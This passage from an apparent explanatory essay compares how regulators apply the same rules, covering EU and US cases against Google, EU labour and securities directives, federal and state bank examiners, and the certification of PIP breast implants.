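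The list gave the Commission some support for objecting to unequal treatment, but neither text mentions a company favouring its own services. The Court of Justice said in 2024 that such favouritism is not unlawful in general, but that the circumstances of this case made it unlawful. The FTC could also use a statute that bans "unfair methods of competition", which can cover conduct that the Sherman Act does not. That wording is broad enough that the commissioners could have brought a case. The difference in text therefore explains only a small part of the difference in outcome.

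More of the difference comes from doctrines that judges have added to the text. European courts hold that a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to impair competition, while American courts give even a monopolist considerable freedom to design its products and choose whom it deals with.

#### Who must persuade a court first

The Commission investigates, decides and imposes the fine, which can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The company must then persuade judges to annul the decision. Under the Sherman Act, the US Department of Justice must sue and win to obtain any remedy, unless the company settles.

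This contrast is weaker for the FTC, which can hold a trial before its own administrative judge and issue an order that the company may challenge in a federal appeals court. But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. An American official with a doubtful case therefore faced years of litigation to get an order changing a web page, while a European official could impose a large fine and defend it later. These procedures gave the FTC more reason to be cautious, but they did not force it to close the case.

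#### The cost of being wrong

Officials who are unsure whether conduct is harmful must weigh the risk of allowing something harmful against the risk of banning something useful. In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), the American judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that wrongful bans are usually worse. New competitors tend to erode a monopoly that officials leave alone, but a mistaken ruling binds later courts and can deter a whole industry from a useful practice. The US Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), warning that mistaken findings against companies discourage the competition that the law should protect.

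Suppose American and European officials apply the same legal text and agree that a new search design has a 40% chance of being harmful, and that banning a harmful design saves consumers €100 million. The expected benefit of a ban is then €40 million. If the Americans think banning a useful design would cost €100 million, the expected loss is 60% of that, or €60 million, and they close the case. If the Europeans put the cost at €50 million, the expected loss is only €30 million, and they ban the design.

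The FTC's decision fits this reasoning, since it emphasised how the new design benefited users. But the facts also differed. Google handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries and, by common estimates at the time, about two-thirds in the United States. The Commission also had four more years to collect evidence, including data showing that some rival services lost most of their traffic from Google after sudden demotions.

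Protectionism is another possible explanation, because Google was a foreign company to the Commission and an important domestic one to the FTC. However, several complainants in Europe were also American. *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers notified to the Commission between 1990 and 2014 and found no evidence that it systematically treated foreign buyers more harshly. Mergers follow different rules from abuses of dominance, so this is only indirect evidence about Google.

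The two systems can also produce similar outcomes. In April 2025 an American judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology, and that September the Commission fined it €2.95 billion for abuses in the same field. This would be hard to explain if the wording of the two laws were the main obstacle to agreement.

### One American statute, several enforcement policies

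Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890. Congress has since increased the penalties but left the description of monopolisation in section 2 essentially unchanged. Enforcement has varied widely. The government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in 1984, and it sued Microsoft in 1998. It then brought no monopoly case of comparable size until it sued Google in October 2020.

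Policy could even reverse within months. In September 2008 the Department of Justice published a report on section 2 that advised against condemning many practices unless their harm was clearly disproportionate to their benefits. New leaders took over after the presidential election and withdrew the report in May 2009, saying it was too cautious.

The 2020 lawsuit concerned contracts under which Google paid to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion under such contracts in 2021. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used them to illegally maintain its monopoly. The Trump administration had filed the case and the Biden administration took it to trial, so the change in policy continued under both parties.

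The judgment didn't support the European view of search bias. A group of states had also accused Google of disadvantaging specialised search services, such as those for hotels and restaurants, on its results page. Mehta dismissed this claim in August 2023, before the trial, because the states had not shown that the practice harmed competition. The claim was the one closest to the European shopping case, and the American court reached much the same result as the FTC had ten years earlier. Enforcement had become stricter towards exclusive contracts, which American courts had long been willing to condemn, but had changed much less on product design.

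The remedy was also milder than might be expected from the finding. The government asked Mehta to force Google to sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default search engine. Mehta gave considerable weight to competition from AI chatbots, which had barely existed when the government sued. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

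### Counting laws and enforcement across countries

Europe and the United States are only two jurisdictions, and both have large, experienced authorities. In *Competition Law Gone Global*, Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019) coded the content of competition laws in 130 jurisdictions from 1889 to 2010, including what each law prohibits and what penalties it allows. A separate dataset records the resources and activities of competition authorities in 100 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2010.

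The separation lets researchers compare countries whose laws are similar but whose authorities have different budgets, or follow one country's enforcement while its law stays the same. Many such comparisons should be possible, because legislatures copied heavily from existing competition laws. A companion study, *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law over American Antitrust Law* (2019), found that other countries had followed the European model more than the American one. Authorities with very different histories and resources are therefore responsible for enforcing provisions that resemble Article 102.

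Such data can show whether better-funded authorities open more cases under similar laws, but not easily why, because a government that cares about competition may both write a strict law and fund its enforcement. The counts also stop in 2010, before the Booking.com and Google decisions. They give every case equal weight, so a ban on one hotel platform's contract clause and a €2.42 billion decision against Google would each count as one case.

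## How European countries applied the same directives and accounting standards

Researchers can learn more about why outcomes diverge by following a few laws through fewer countries than the competition datasets cover. EU directives suit this approach because every member state must write them into national law by the same deadline. Political scientists have used interviews to find out where the process fails, and economists have used stock market data to measure what changed once the national laws took effect.

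### Six labour directives in fifteen countries

In *Complying with Europe*, Falkner, Treib and colleagues (2005) followed six labour directives from the 1990s through the fifteen countries that were in the EU before its 2004 enlargement. The directives covered written employment terms, parental leave, working time, and the protection of pregnant, young and part-time workers. The team interviewed more than 180 experts from ministries, interest groups and labour inspectorates. For each of the 90 cases, one directive in one country, they worked out when national law met the directive's standards in all but minor details and asked how well the authorities enforced that law.

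Most countries were very late in writing the directives into national law. Hartlapp and Falkner (2008), in *Problems of operationalisation and data in EU compliance research*, report that the average delay was 34.8 months and that 44% of the national measures were still flawed years after the deadline. The true average delay must be longer, because in 17 cases the country had not produced an essentially correct law by the time the study ended.

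Official figures for the same cases give an average delay of only 18.5 months. The European Commission's annual reports recorded when a government said it had transposed a directive, not whether the law was correct or complete. Belgium once notified a draft that never became law. Over the six directives, the gap between the official dates and the researchers' own dates totaled 82.5 months for Britain and 238 months for Germany. Rankings based on official dates therefore partly reflect how governments report.

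#### Four worlds of compliance

The team first tried two standard explanations. One was that countries resist a directive more when it departs further from their existing law. The other was that transposition slows down when more parties or institutions can block it. Neither explained the results across all fifteen countries, and the team concluded that different causes dominated in different groups of countries, which they called "worlds of compliance".

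| World | Countries | Writing the directive into law | Applying it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | Usually on time and correct | Usually effective |
| Domestic politics | Austria, Belgium, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain | Depends on what parties and interest groups want | Usually effective |
| Transposition neglect | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | Officials often do nothing until the Commission intervenes | Mixed |
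| Dead letters | Czech Republic, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia | Depends on what parties and interest groups want | Often fails |

Falkner and Treib (2007) added a fourth world in *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?*, after studying three directives on working time and equal treatment in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had joined the EU in 2004. They then moved Ireland and Italy into it from the world of neglect.

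On paper, the four new members did better than the older ones, partly because most of the deadlines fell before they joined, when the EU could still withhold membership. Even their correct laws differed from one another. Slovakia's centre-right government used all the flexibility in the working time directive and let individual employers agree looser hours with their workers without a union. The Czech centre-left government sided with the unions and rejected employers' calls for more flexibility. The directive permitted both choices, so some of this divergence came from the text itself.

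The bigger problem was that many of these laws had little effect. Hospital staff worked far beyond the legal limits, and employees in several industries accepted illegal overtime because they needed the money. Employers tended to avoid hiring younger women who might become pregnant. Workers rarely sued, because they didn't know their rights or feared losing their jobs. Unions, which might have sued or complained on their behalf, represented only 17% of employees in Hungary, compared with around 80% in Denmark and Sweden. A Czech worker who did go to court could wait up to three years for a first ruling.

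Labour inspectors did little to fill the gap. They concentrated on workplace safety and undeclared work, and many had technical training of little use in discrimination cases. Employee representatives in Slovakia and Slovenia also accused them of deliberately sparing firms in financial difficulty. Falkner and Treib did not think there were too few inspectors or that they lacked legal powers, so hiring more with the same training and priorities would probably have changed little. The courts, however, clearly did need more resources.

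#### Whether the groups predict anything

The typology was built from 90 cases and may not apply beyond them. *In search of the worlds of compliance* (Toshkov, 2007) tested the original three groups in several ways, starting with whether a law-abiding culture sets the Nordic countries apart. In European surveys, Italians and Greeks agreed most strongly that people should always obey the law, although both countries were then in the neglect group. The differences between countries were small. Trust in other people matched the groups better, with the three Nordic countries at the top.

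Toshkov then returned to the 90 cases and compared how quickly each group had transposed the directives. The differences were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.299). The Nordic countries met more deadlines, but about two years after the deadline the domestic politics group began to overtake them. When a Nordic country is late, the obstacle is often serious. *Compliance with EU Social Policies in Old and New Member States* (Falkner, 2010) gives the example of Denmark and Sweden, where unions and employers traditionally set working conditions through collective agreements. The directives had to cover every worker, and these agreements could not.

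The last test used the Commission's figures for seven policy fields between 1998 and 2005. On average, a law observance country had 6.1 overdue directives per field each year, a domestic politics country 7.7 and a neglect country 10.1, as expected. But the neglect group's figures varied more than the domestic politics group's, with a standard deviation of 9.1 against 7.6. The typology implies that the domestic politics countries should be the most erratic, since they transpose directives they like promptly and delay those they don't.

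Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues (*In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*, 2007) replied that their groups describe how countries typically handle a directive and were never meant to rank results. They also objected to the quality of the data. That objection is fair for the Commission's figures, given how differently governments report, but it doesn't affect the test on the team's own 90 cases. Their first defence also makes the groups less useful. If a country's group is a poor guide to how late or faulty its laws will be, it may help to explain a failure afterwards, but lawmakers can't use it to predict where the next directive will fail.

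Toshkov looked only at the writing of national laws, so these tests do not address the dead letters finding. That finding's own weakness is that it rests largely on twelve cases in four countries. It still matters to anyone who judges a shared rule by how many governments have adopted it, because these four countries adopted the rules fairly well and then largely failed to apply them.

Countries' responses to a recent directive on pay transparency fit the old groups badly. The Local's *Only 3 countries met deadline for new EU pay transparency rules* (2026) reports that the European Trade Union Confederation found laws in place only in Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Sweden, supposedly a model of law observance, was completely opposed to transposing the directive. Italy and Slovakia belong to the dead letters group, so their meeting the deadline is consistent with the typology, but it will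 take years to learn whether employers there obey the new laws.

### Two securities directives with different start dates

Interviews can show why a law fails, but they are less useful for measuring its effect when it works. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2011; final version 2016) measured this effect for two stock-market directives. The market abuse directive covered insider trading and price manipulation, and the transparency directive covered companies' financial reports.

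Earlier laws already covered much of what the directives required, so the directives mainly strengthened supervision. In Sweden, for example, the stock exchanges reviewed companies' annual reports until July 2007, when a public authority took over with a stricter system. The study therefore measures the effect of new supervisors and powers at least as much as that of new rules for companies.

#### What the researchers measured

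The outcome was market liquidity, which is how easily and cheaply people can trade a share without moving its price. Insider trading reduces liquidity because dealers fear trading with someone who knows more than they do. Suppose a dealer buys a share at €9.90 and sells it at €10.10. The difference, called the bid-ask spread, is 2% of the €10 midpoint and helps cover the dealer's losses to insiders. If the authorities deter insider trading, the dealer can afford a narrower spread.

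The researchers combined four measures into one index: the spread, how much a given amount of trading moves the price, how often a whole day passes without a price change, and an estimate of the total cost of buying and selling a share. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that extracts what related measures have in common.

#### How the start dates identify an effect

The researchers estimated each directive's effect on liquidity by comparing countries that had already implemented it with countries that had not. They could do this because national laws took effect at different times, between April 2004 and January 2007 for the market abuse directive and between January 2007 and August 2009 for the transparency directive. Simply comparing liquidity before and after a directive would be misleading, because markets change for many other reasons.

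As in the comparison of European hotels with Canadian ones, the method attributes to the new law only the improvement beyond that in countries where the law is not yet in force. But here those countries later provide another test, because they should show an extra improvement when their own laws take effect. An unrelated event could produce the same pattern only if it happened in each country just as its law took effect.

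In simplified form, the researchers estimated this equation for each company in each quarter:

log(illiquidity) = a + b₁ × market abuse law + b₂ × transparency law + controls + fixed effects

Each law variable is 0 before the national law takes effect and 1 afterwards. The controls include company size, trading volume and other EU securities laws. The fixed effects account for lasting differences between countries and industries, as well as changes common to all countries in a given quarter.

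The data covered 4,846 companies in 26 countries from 2001 to mid-2011. The estimate of b₁ was −0.115. Since e^−0.115 is about 0.89, illiquidity fell by about 11% after the market abuse law took effect. The estimate of b₂ was −0.093, which corresponds to a fall of about 9%. The researchers calculated that each directive saved investors in the average company between $130,000 and $430,000 a year in trading costs.

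Governments would have needed unusual foresight to time their laws to coincide with improving markets, because in five large countries an average of 13 months passed between the publication of a draft law and its start date. Liquidity also did not rise significantly in the year before the laws began. When the researchers assigned false start dates at random 500 times, none of the false dates produced as large an effect as the real dates did.

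Their closest comparison was between companies in the same country. Germany, Ireland and Britain each have large stock markets that the directives covered only partly or not at all. The researchers matched companies on these markets with similar ones on the same country's regulated markets. Each pair shared courts, a government and an economy, yet liquidity improved more for the companies that the directives fully covered.

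#### Why countries grew further apart

The researchers divided the countries using a 2003 index of how well governments make and carry out sound regulation. Liquidity improved in the countries with strong earlier regulation, while the change in the others was close to zero. If common rules brought countries together, the largest gains should have appeared where earlier regulation was weak.

The study also compared countries by how strictly each had implemented the directives. Its measures of strictness included the maximum fine, the supervisor's legal powers, whether enforcement had become more active, and growth in the supervisor's staff relative to the number of listed companies. Countries that combined strong earlier regulation with strict implementation gained more than 20%, about twice the average. In countries with weak earlier regulation, even strict implementation generally brought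 no detectable gain.

Suppose trading costs are 80 in a well-regulated country and 100 in a poorly regulated one, and both adopt the same directive. If it cuts costs by 20% in the first country, to 64, and has no effect in the second, the gap grows from 20 points to 36, although neither country is worse off.

The researchers call this persistence of old differences hysteresis. They suggest that whatever weakened earlier regulation, such as political pressure, tight budgets or an inefficient bureaucracy, also weakens new rules. A country might therefore need to reform several institutions together before a single directive has much effect.

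The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. The start dates were largely accidental, but the quality of a country's earlier regulation was not, and countries with good regulators differ from others in many ways. When the researchers tested strictness by itself, the differences between strict and lenient countries were often too uncertain to rule out chance. National laws also set different maximum fines, so part of what the researchers counted as strictness was a difference in legal text.

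The study did not measure what the directives cost. If a poorly regulated country gained little from them, its government may have had good reason to spend little on enforcing them. Low spending could therefore be partly a result of weak outcomes as well as a cause of them.

### New accounting standards with and without new enforcement

Accounting offers a closer test of identical wording because the EU imposed common standards through a regulation rather than a directive. From 2005, it required listed companies to prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). Early studies found that liquidity improved when companies switched, and the European Commission's evaluation cited research showing that IFRS had made it cheaper for companies to raise money.

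Christensen, Hail and Leuz doubted that the new standards had caused the improvement in liquidity, because some countries had reformed enforcement at about the same time. Britain, for instance, introduced proactive reviews of company accounts along with IFRS. Leuz summarises their 2013 study in *Opportunities and Challenges for Evidence-Informed Standard Setting and Regulation*. Liquidity improved around the switch to IFRS in five countries that also changed enforcement. The study found no improvement where only the standards changed, even in countries with strong institutions, but it did find gains around changes in enforcement that happened without a switch to IFRS.

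Companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily before 2005 help show whether the five countries needed both the new standards and the changes in enforcement. When the standards became compulsory, these companies kept the accounting rules they already used, while enforcement around them changed. Companies switching for the first time experienced both changes. The two groups gained about the same, which suggests that the new standards did not contribute much, even when combined with the changes in enforcement.

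Easier comparison with competitors' accounts seems unlikely to explain much of the voluntary adopters' gain in liquidity, because competitors switched in the other countries too and liquidity did not improve there.

The new standards were probably not the main source of the gains in liquidity, but Leuz stresses that the study doesn't prove that enforcement caused the gains. The five governments chose to reform enforcement, and they may have made other improvements at the same time. Another country that copied the reforms might not see the same gains. IFRS may also have had benefits that don't show up in liquidity.

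### Courts, budgets and tradition

The securities study is good at separating the effect of a new law from other changes in European markets, but much less able to show which features of a country make the law work. It repeated the comparison using other measures in place of the 2003 index, including the rule of law, public enforcement and audit quality, and found similar results. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one flawed index. But the similar results also mean that the data can't distinguish the effects of good courts, regulators and auditors, because the same countries tend to have all three.

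The effect of budgets is slightly easier to examine, since the researchers knew how fast each supervisor's staff had grown. Liquidity rose more where staff had grown more, mainly in countries that already regulated well. Together with the evidence on labour inspectors in Central Europe, this suggests that money helps most where an authority already knows how to use it. However, a government that expands a supervisor's staff may also give it more political support, and we cannot tell from staff numbers alone which of the two mattered.

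Regulator culture is the hardest factor to isolate. In the labour study, researchers inferred it from interviews, and Toshkov's surveys of public attitudes found little evidence of a special Nordic respect for law. The surveys may have missed the relevant habits, which could exist among the officials who handle directives without being common in the population.

Leuz suggests that lawmakers could make such questions easier to answer by planning for evaluation when they write a rule. They could introduce the rule in stages, run pilots and require authorities to collect the data needed. For example, an American rule on shares traded outside the main exchanges took effect at different times for different companies, depending on their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify their shares. Ticker symbols have little to do with a company's honesty or its regulator's budget, so the order was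 nearly random.

The same idea could help separate the effects of budgets from those of tradition. If the EU paid for extra inspectors in every member state but drew lots to decide which countries received them first, the early and late countries would on average have similar courts and habits. With only 27 countries the comparison would be rough, and governments might object to waiting. But any difference before the late countries received their inspectors would be much easier to attribute to the money.

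## American banks examined in turn by federal and state supervisors

American banking allows a closer comparison of supervisors than the European securities and accounting studies did. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting thousands of banks, rating each one under the same rules and on the same scale. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2014) to measure how much the two kinds of supervisor differ and to test several explanations for the difference.

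### The rotation and the ratings

An American commercial bank can get its charter, or licence, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Nearly 70% of American commercial banks have two supervisors in this way, according to *Fixing the Fracture*, a 2025 policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR by Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study.

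Comparing banks under different supervisors would normally be misleading, because a bank can choose its supervisor by changing its charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, when its existing federal regulators were becoming stricter about its property appraisals and some risky mortgages. If lenient supervisors attract risky banks, a difference in ratings may be due to the banks rather than their supervisors.

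The Riegle Act of 1994 largely removed this problem for routine examinations. It led federal agencies to accept state examinations in place of their own, so that banks would not be inspected twice in the same year. Federal and state supervisors then agreed to alternate, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. Which supervisor examined a bank next therefore depended on the schedule, not on the bank's condition. Only banks with good ratings took part, and the largest were excluded.

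Examiners read a bank's documents, review its loans and meet its managers. They then give it a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The scale runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The rating affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance, whether it can borrow from the Federal Reserve, and whether it may merge or open branches.

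### One bank across four examinations

Two imaginary banks show how the comparison works.

| Examination | Lead examiner | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | State | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Federal | 2 | 1 |
| Third | State | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | Federal | 2 | 2 |
| Federal average minus state average | | 1 | 0 |

Bank A's rating changes whenever the examiner does. Bank B gets worse halfway through, and both supervisors notice.

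Bank A alone is weak evidence, because its condition might really have gone up and down. A steady decline could also make one examiner look tougher. If a bank were rated 1, 2, 2 and 3 in turn and the state went first, the federal examiner would look one point tougher. If the federal examiner went first, the state would look one point tougher. Roughly half the banks started with each kind of examiner, so the effects of such declines should largely cancel out.

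Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average gap with this equation, in simplified form:

rating = bank effect + quarter effect + b × federal

The bank effect is the bank's usual level, so each bank is compared only with itself. The quarter effect removes changes common to all banks, as in the securities study. "Federal" is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did.

The data covered 6,626 banks and about 45,000 ratings from 1996 to 2010. The estimate of b was 0.095. A gap of this size would arise if federal examiners rated about one bank in ten a point worse than state examiners did and agreed on the rest. Ratings seldom change, so even this gap is about a third of the typical variation in one bank's rating over time. It appeared in all six components and was smallest for liquidity (0.057) and largest for management (0.119), where examiners have the most room for judgment.

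### Downgrades and reversals

| Change in rating | By federal examiners | By state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues describe federal supervisors as downgrading banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The ratio is 1.6 to 1 for all downgrades and 2.2 to 1 for severe ones. The Federal Reserve differed more from the states than the FDIC did, issuing 73% of the downgrades at the banks that it and the states took turns examining.

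State examiners then partly reversed the federal decisions. Among banks that started with a federal examination, the average rating rose by 0.07 points at that examination and fell by about 0.05 at the next, state-led one. In the first draft of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had reported that states did not systematically overturn federal decisions, so this result is more sensitive to the method of analysis than the basic gap between federal and state ratings is.

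Some upgrades may also have been deserved, because a bank can fix a problem between examinations. Such fixes could explain why ratings recovered, but not why federal examiners made most of the downgrades.

The start of the rotation provides a separate check. Before it, both supervisors oversaw each state-chartered bank in every period. When they began to alternate, these banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The researchers infer that alternation made supervision more lenient, assuming the tougher supervisor's view had prevailed when both oversaw a bank.

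### What the banks reported

Banks also reported different figures under each supervisor. Nonperforming loans, mostly those at least 90 days overdue, were 0.04 percentage points higher after a federal examination than after a state one, against an average of 1.16% of all loans. The return on assets was 0.017 points lower, against an average of 0.96%. The main capital ratio was 0.07 points higher, against an average of 16.1%, though this result was only marginally significant. Lending grew at about the same rate under both.

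These changes are small. They probably occurred because federal examiners gave banks less freedom over when to admit a loss, since a federal examiner's arrival did not make borrowers stop paying. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides evidence for this explanation. It found that banks on the rotation were more likely to correct previously submitted accounts after a federal examination than after a state one.

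Banks knew which supervisor was coming and began some of the adjustment up to six months before the federal examiners arrived. The measured gap in ratings may therefore understate how differently federal and state supervisors would judge an unprepared bank.

### Why federal and state supervisors differed

The gap was much wider in some states than in others, and it changed over time. Agarwal and colleagues used this variation to test three explanations: that state officials protect the local economy, that they lack the means to do the job well, and that banks have captured or corrupted them. They used several measures for each explanation and tested whether the gap was wider where or when each measure was higher. The table gives the change in the gap for an increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference) in each measure, with the other measures for the same explanation held constant.

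| Explanation | Measure | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local economy | Unemployment | +0.054 |
| | Growth in house prices | −0.021 |
| Staff and resources | Department's budget relative to bank assets supervised | None detectable |
| | Examiners per bank | None detectable |
| | Share of budget spent on training | None detectable |
| | Share of examiners with over five years' experience | −0.015 (weak evidence) |
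| | Share of examiners who later took jobs in finance | −0.026 |
| Corruption | Officials convicted of corruption | None detectable |
| | Rankings of integrity laws and of institutions | None detectable |
| | State and local spending per person | +0.059 |

#### The local economy

A harsh rating can lead to a bank's closure or its sale to a larger bank from another state, and either can reduce local jobs and lending. State officials have more reason to worry about this than federal ones, especially in a slump. As this explanation predicts, the gap between federal and state ratings widened by more than half when unemployment rose by one standard deviation. The researchers consider concern for the local economy the most important cause of the gap.

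The test measures only the difference between the two supervisors, so it cannot show which of them changed. Federal examiners may have become stricter in bad times while state examiners did not change. A slump also leaves some banks much weaker than others, which gives examiners more to disagree about.

#### Staff and resources

Neither the amount of money nor the number of examiners made a detectable difference. Skill seems to have mattered more. States with more experienced examiners were closer to the federal standard, and so were states that spent a larger share of their budget on training, although the training result disappeared once the other measures were included. Lack of skill can lead to lenient ratings, because an examiner who overlooks bad loans will rate a bank too highly. Similarly, the training and priorities of labour inspectors in Central Europe were a bigger problem than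 their numbers.

#### Jobs in the industry

The gap was narrower in states where more former examiners had moved into finance. The researchers counted these moves using CVs from a networking website, to test whether examiners were lenient towards firms that might later hire them. Critics of regulators often suspect this "revolving door" effect, but it should have made the gap wider in states with more such moves.

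The authors treat these moves as a sign of skill, since banks presumably hire the better examiners. The same figure therefore counts as evidence for the skill explanation and against the revolving-door explanation. It is a rough measure for both purposes, because not every examiner posts a CV, and one who wants a bank job might try to impress the bank by being thorough.

#### Corruption and fees

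Most measures of corruption had no detectable relation to the gap. The exception was public spending per person, which some economists associate with corrupt government and which had about as large an effect as unemployment. The authors doubt that this shows capture by banks, and high spending can have many innocent causes. Still, their conclusion that there is "no support" for corruption as an explanation is slightly stronger than this result allows.

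They could not directly test whether fees made states more lenient. States charge banks for supervision, and larger banks pay more, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. The gap between federal and state ratings was about a third wider for banks one standard deviation larger, as expected if states want to keep the banks that pay them most. But larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand and can change charters more easily, any of which might explain the wider gap. The first draft gave more weight to fees and capture by the industry. When a journalist asked about this for *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), Seru said that the evidence was not conclusive.

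#### What remains of the average gap

All these tests explain differences in leniency among states better than they explain why the average state was more lenient than the federal agencies. At average levels of unemployment and examiner skill, the gap was still about 0.095. Concern for the local economy may explain much of this gap, since a state department always has more at stake there than a federal agency does. Regulator culture could also explain some of it, but the study did not measure culture.

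### Leniency and bank failures

States with a wider gap had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A bank whose past ratings showed a gap one standard deviation wider was also 40% more likely to become a "problem bank". This held when the researchers allowed for the bank's average past rating and for how much its examiners had disagreed in either direction.

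The authors don't claim that leniency caused the failures. A collapse in local house prices could ruin banks and make state officials reluctant to act. A "problem bank" is defined as one rated 4 or 5, so that test partly uses examiners' past ratings to predict their later ones.

Correia and colleagues came closer to a causal test by looking at the months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Some banks on the rotation were due for a federal examination in those months because the state had led the previous one. These banks were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2013, when the average failure rate was 3.4%. Strict supervision in this crisis therefore led to more failures, so it is harder to blame leniency for the failures in lenient states.

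But the strictly supervised banks that failed did so more than a year sooner, and their failures cost the deposit insurance fund less, by about 9% of the bank's assets, compared with an average cost of 22%. This supports the view that delay is expensive, though the estimate comes from only 116 failures. Strictness also reduced lending to borrowers, which was about 6% lower at the strictly supervised banks by the end of 2013, but the difference had disappeared by 2018.

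### Rotation as a research design

The rotation works as an experiment because the order of examiners doesn't depend on the bank's condition and both use the same rating scale. Other regulators could copy it wherever two qualified bodies can take turns, including in AI audits. Its main weakness is that each examiner sees the bank after the other has been there. A federal examiner who expects the state to be lenient next year might downgrade a bank early to compensate. The estimated gap between their ratings would then include a reaction to the other supervisor, and could be wider than if each worked alone.

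State and federal officials raised other objections in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Bill Haraf, then California's banking commissioner, noted that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve and that banks change between examinations. Seru replied that such changes should not point in one direction for 15 years. The concern about the authors' employer is harder to settle because the ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. Esther George, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said that the agencies discuss banks with each other throughout the cycle. If so, they probably agree more than they would working separately.

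The sample also limits how far the results apply. It excluded banks already in trouble, and the average bank in it had assets of between $95 million and $160 million in 1996. A state may treat a local bank differently from a multinational technology company, and other countries divide supervision in other ways.

The study does not establish that the tougher ratings were more accurate. A direct test would be to check whether banks that a state rated 2 and a federal agency rated 3 later failed as often as other banks rated 3.

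Individual examiners differ as well. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, compared each rating with the one predicted from the bank's figures. Examiners departed from the prediction by an average of 0.12 points, which is more than the gap between federal and state supervisors, although this average counts departures in both directions. The researchers estimated that, at each examination, a bank that would otherwise get a 2 had a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 or worse because of who examined it.

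Yet examiners' judgment also added information, since their ratings predicted trouble better than a simple formula based on the bank's figures. *Weighted Noise* (2024), a later version of the study, reports that examiners gave nearly half the weight to the quality of management, and that moderately limiting the weight of such subjective components made ratings more accurate. Management was also the component on which federal and state examiners disagreed most.

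## Private certifiers: breast implants in Europe and pollution audits in India

The study of American bank ratings could not test directly whether fees make examiners lenient. The conflict of interest is stronger for private certifiers, because their clients usually choose them as well as pay them. The EU relies on such certifiers for medical devices, and one of them, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly approved the quality system of a company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, and measured the effect on the audits and the pollution.

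### Choosing a certifier

*Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) contrasts the European system with the American one, in which a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, assesses whether a company may sell a medical device. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, a manufacturer of higher-risk products instead hired a notified body, a certifier authorised by a member state. The manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state and paid its fee. With the certificate, it could put the CE mark on the device, and doctors all over Europe could use it, as a 2012 BMJ blog post explains. Each member state supervised its own notified bodies, so patients in one country depended on the supervisors in all the others.

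Under this arrangement, manufacturers could seek out the most lenient certifiers, so a high average standard gave little protection. In 2012 there were 78 notified bodies for medical devices. Suppose each had a 5% chance of passing a particular unsafe implant. If an authority assigned one at random, the implant would have a 5% chance of reaching patients. A manufacturer that could try 14 in turn would have a 51% chance of finding one that passed it (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The example exaggerates the danger somewhat, because each application takes time and money and certifiers may well spot the same faults.

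### The PIP fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant maker, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality system for designing, making and checking its implants, and to examine the design file. In a quality system audit, which is also the basis of AI management-system certificates, the auditor checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, but might never test the product.

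The design file specified a medical gel made by the American firm Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheaper gel of its own. TÜV Rheinland always announced its visits. Before each one, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid all traces of the other, according to the German Federal Court of Justice's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). TÜV Rheinland renewed its approval of the quality system in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also certified the implant's design in March 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class.

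French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants were prone to rupture early, so authorities in several countries advised women to have them removed as a precaution. The reinsurer Gen Re estimated that there were more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that about 5,000 of the women who received the implants lived in Germany. PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, and a French court later convicted its managers of fraud. With little hope of compensation from PIP, thousands of women sued the certifier.

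### One directive in French and German courts
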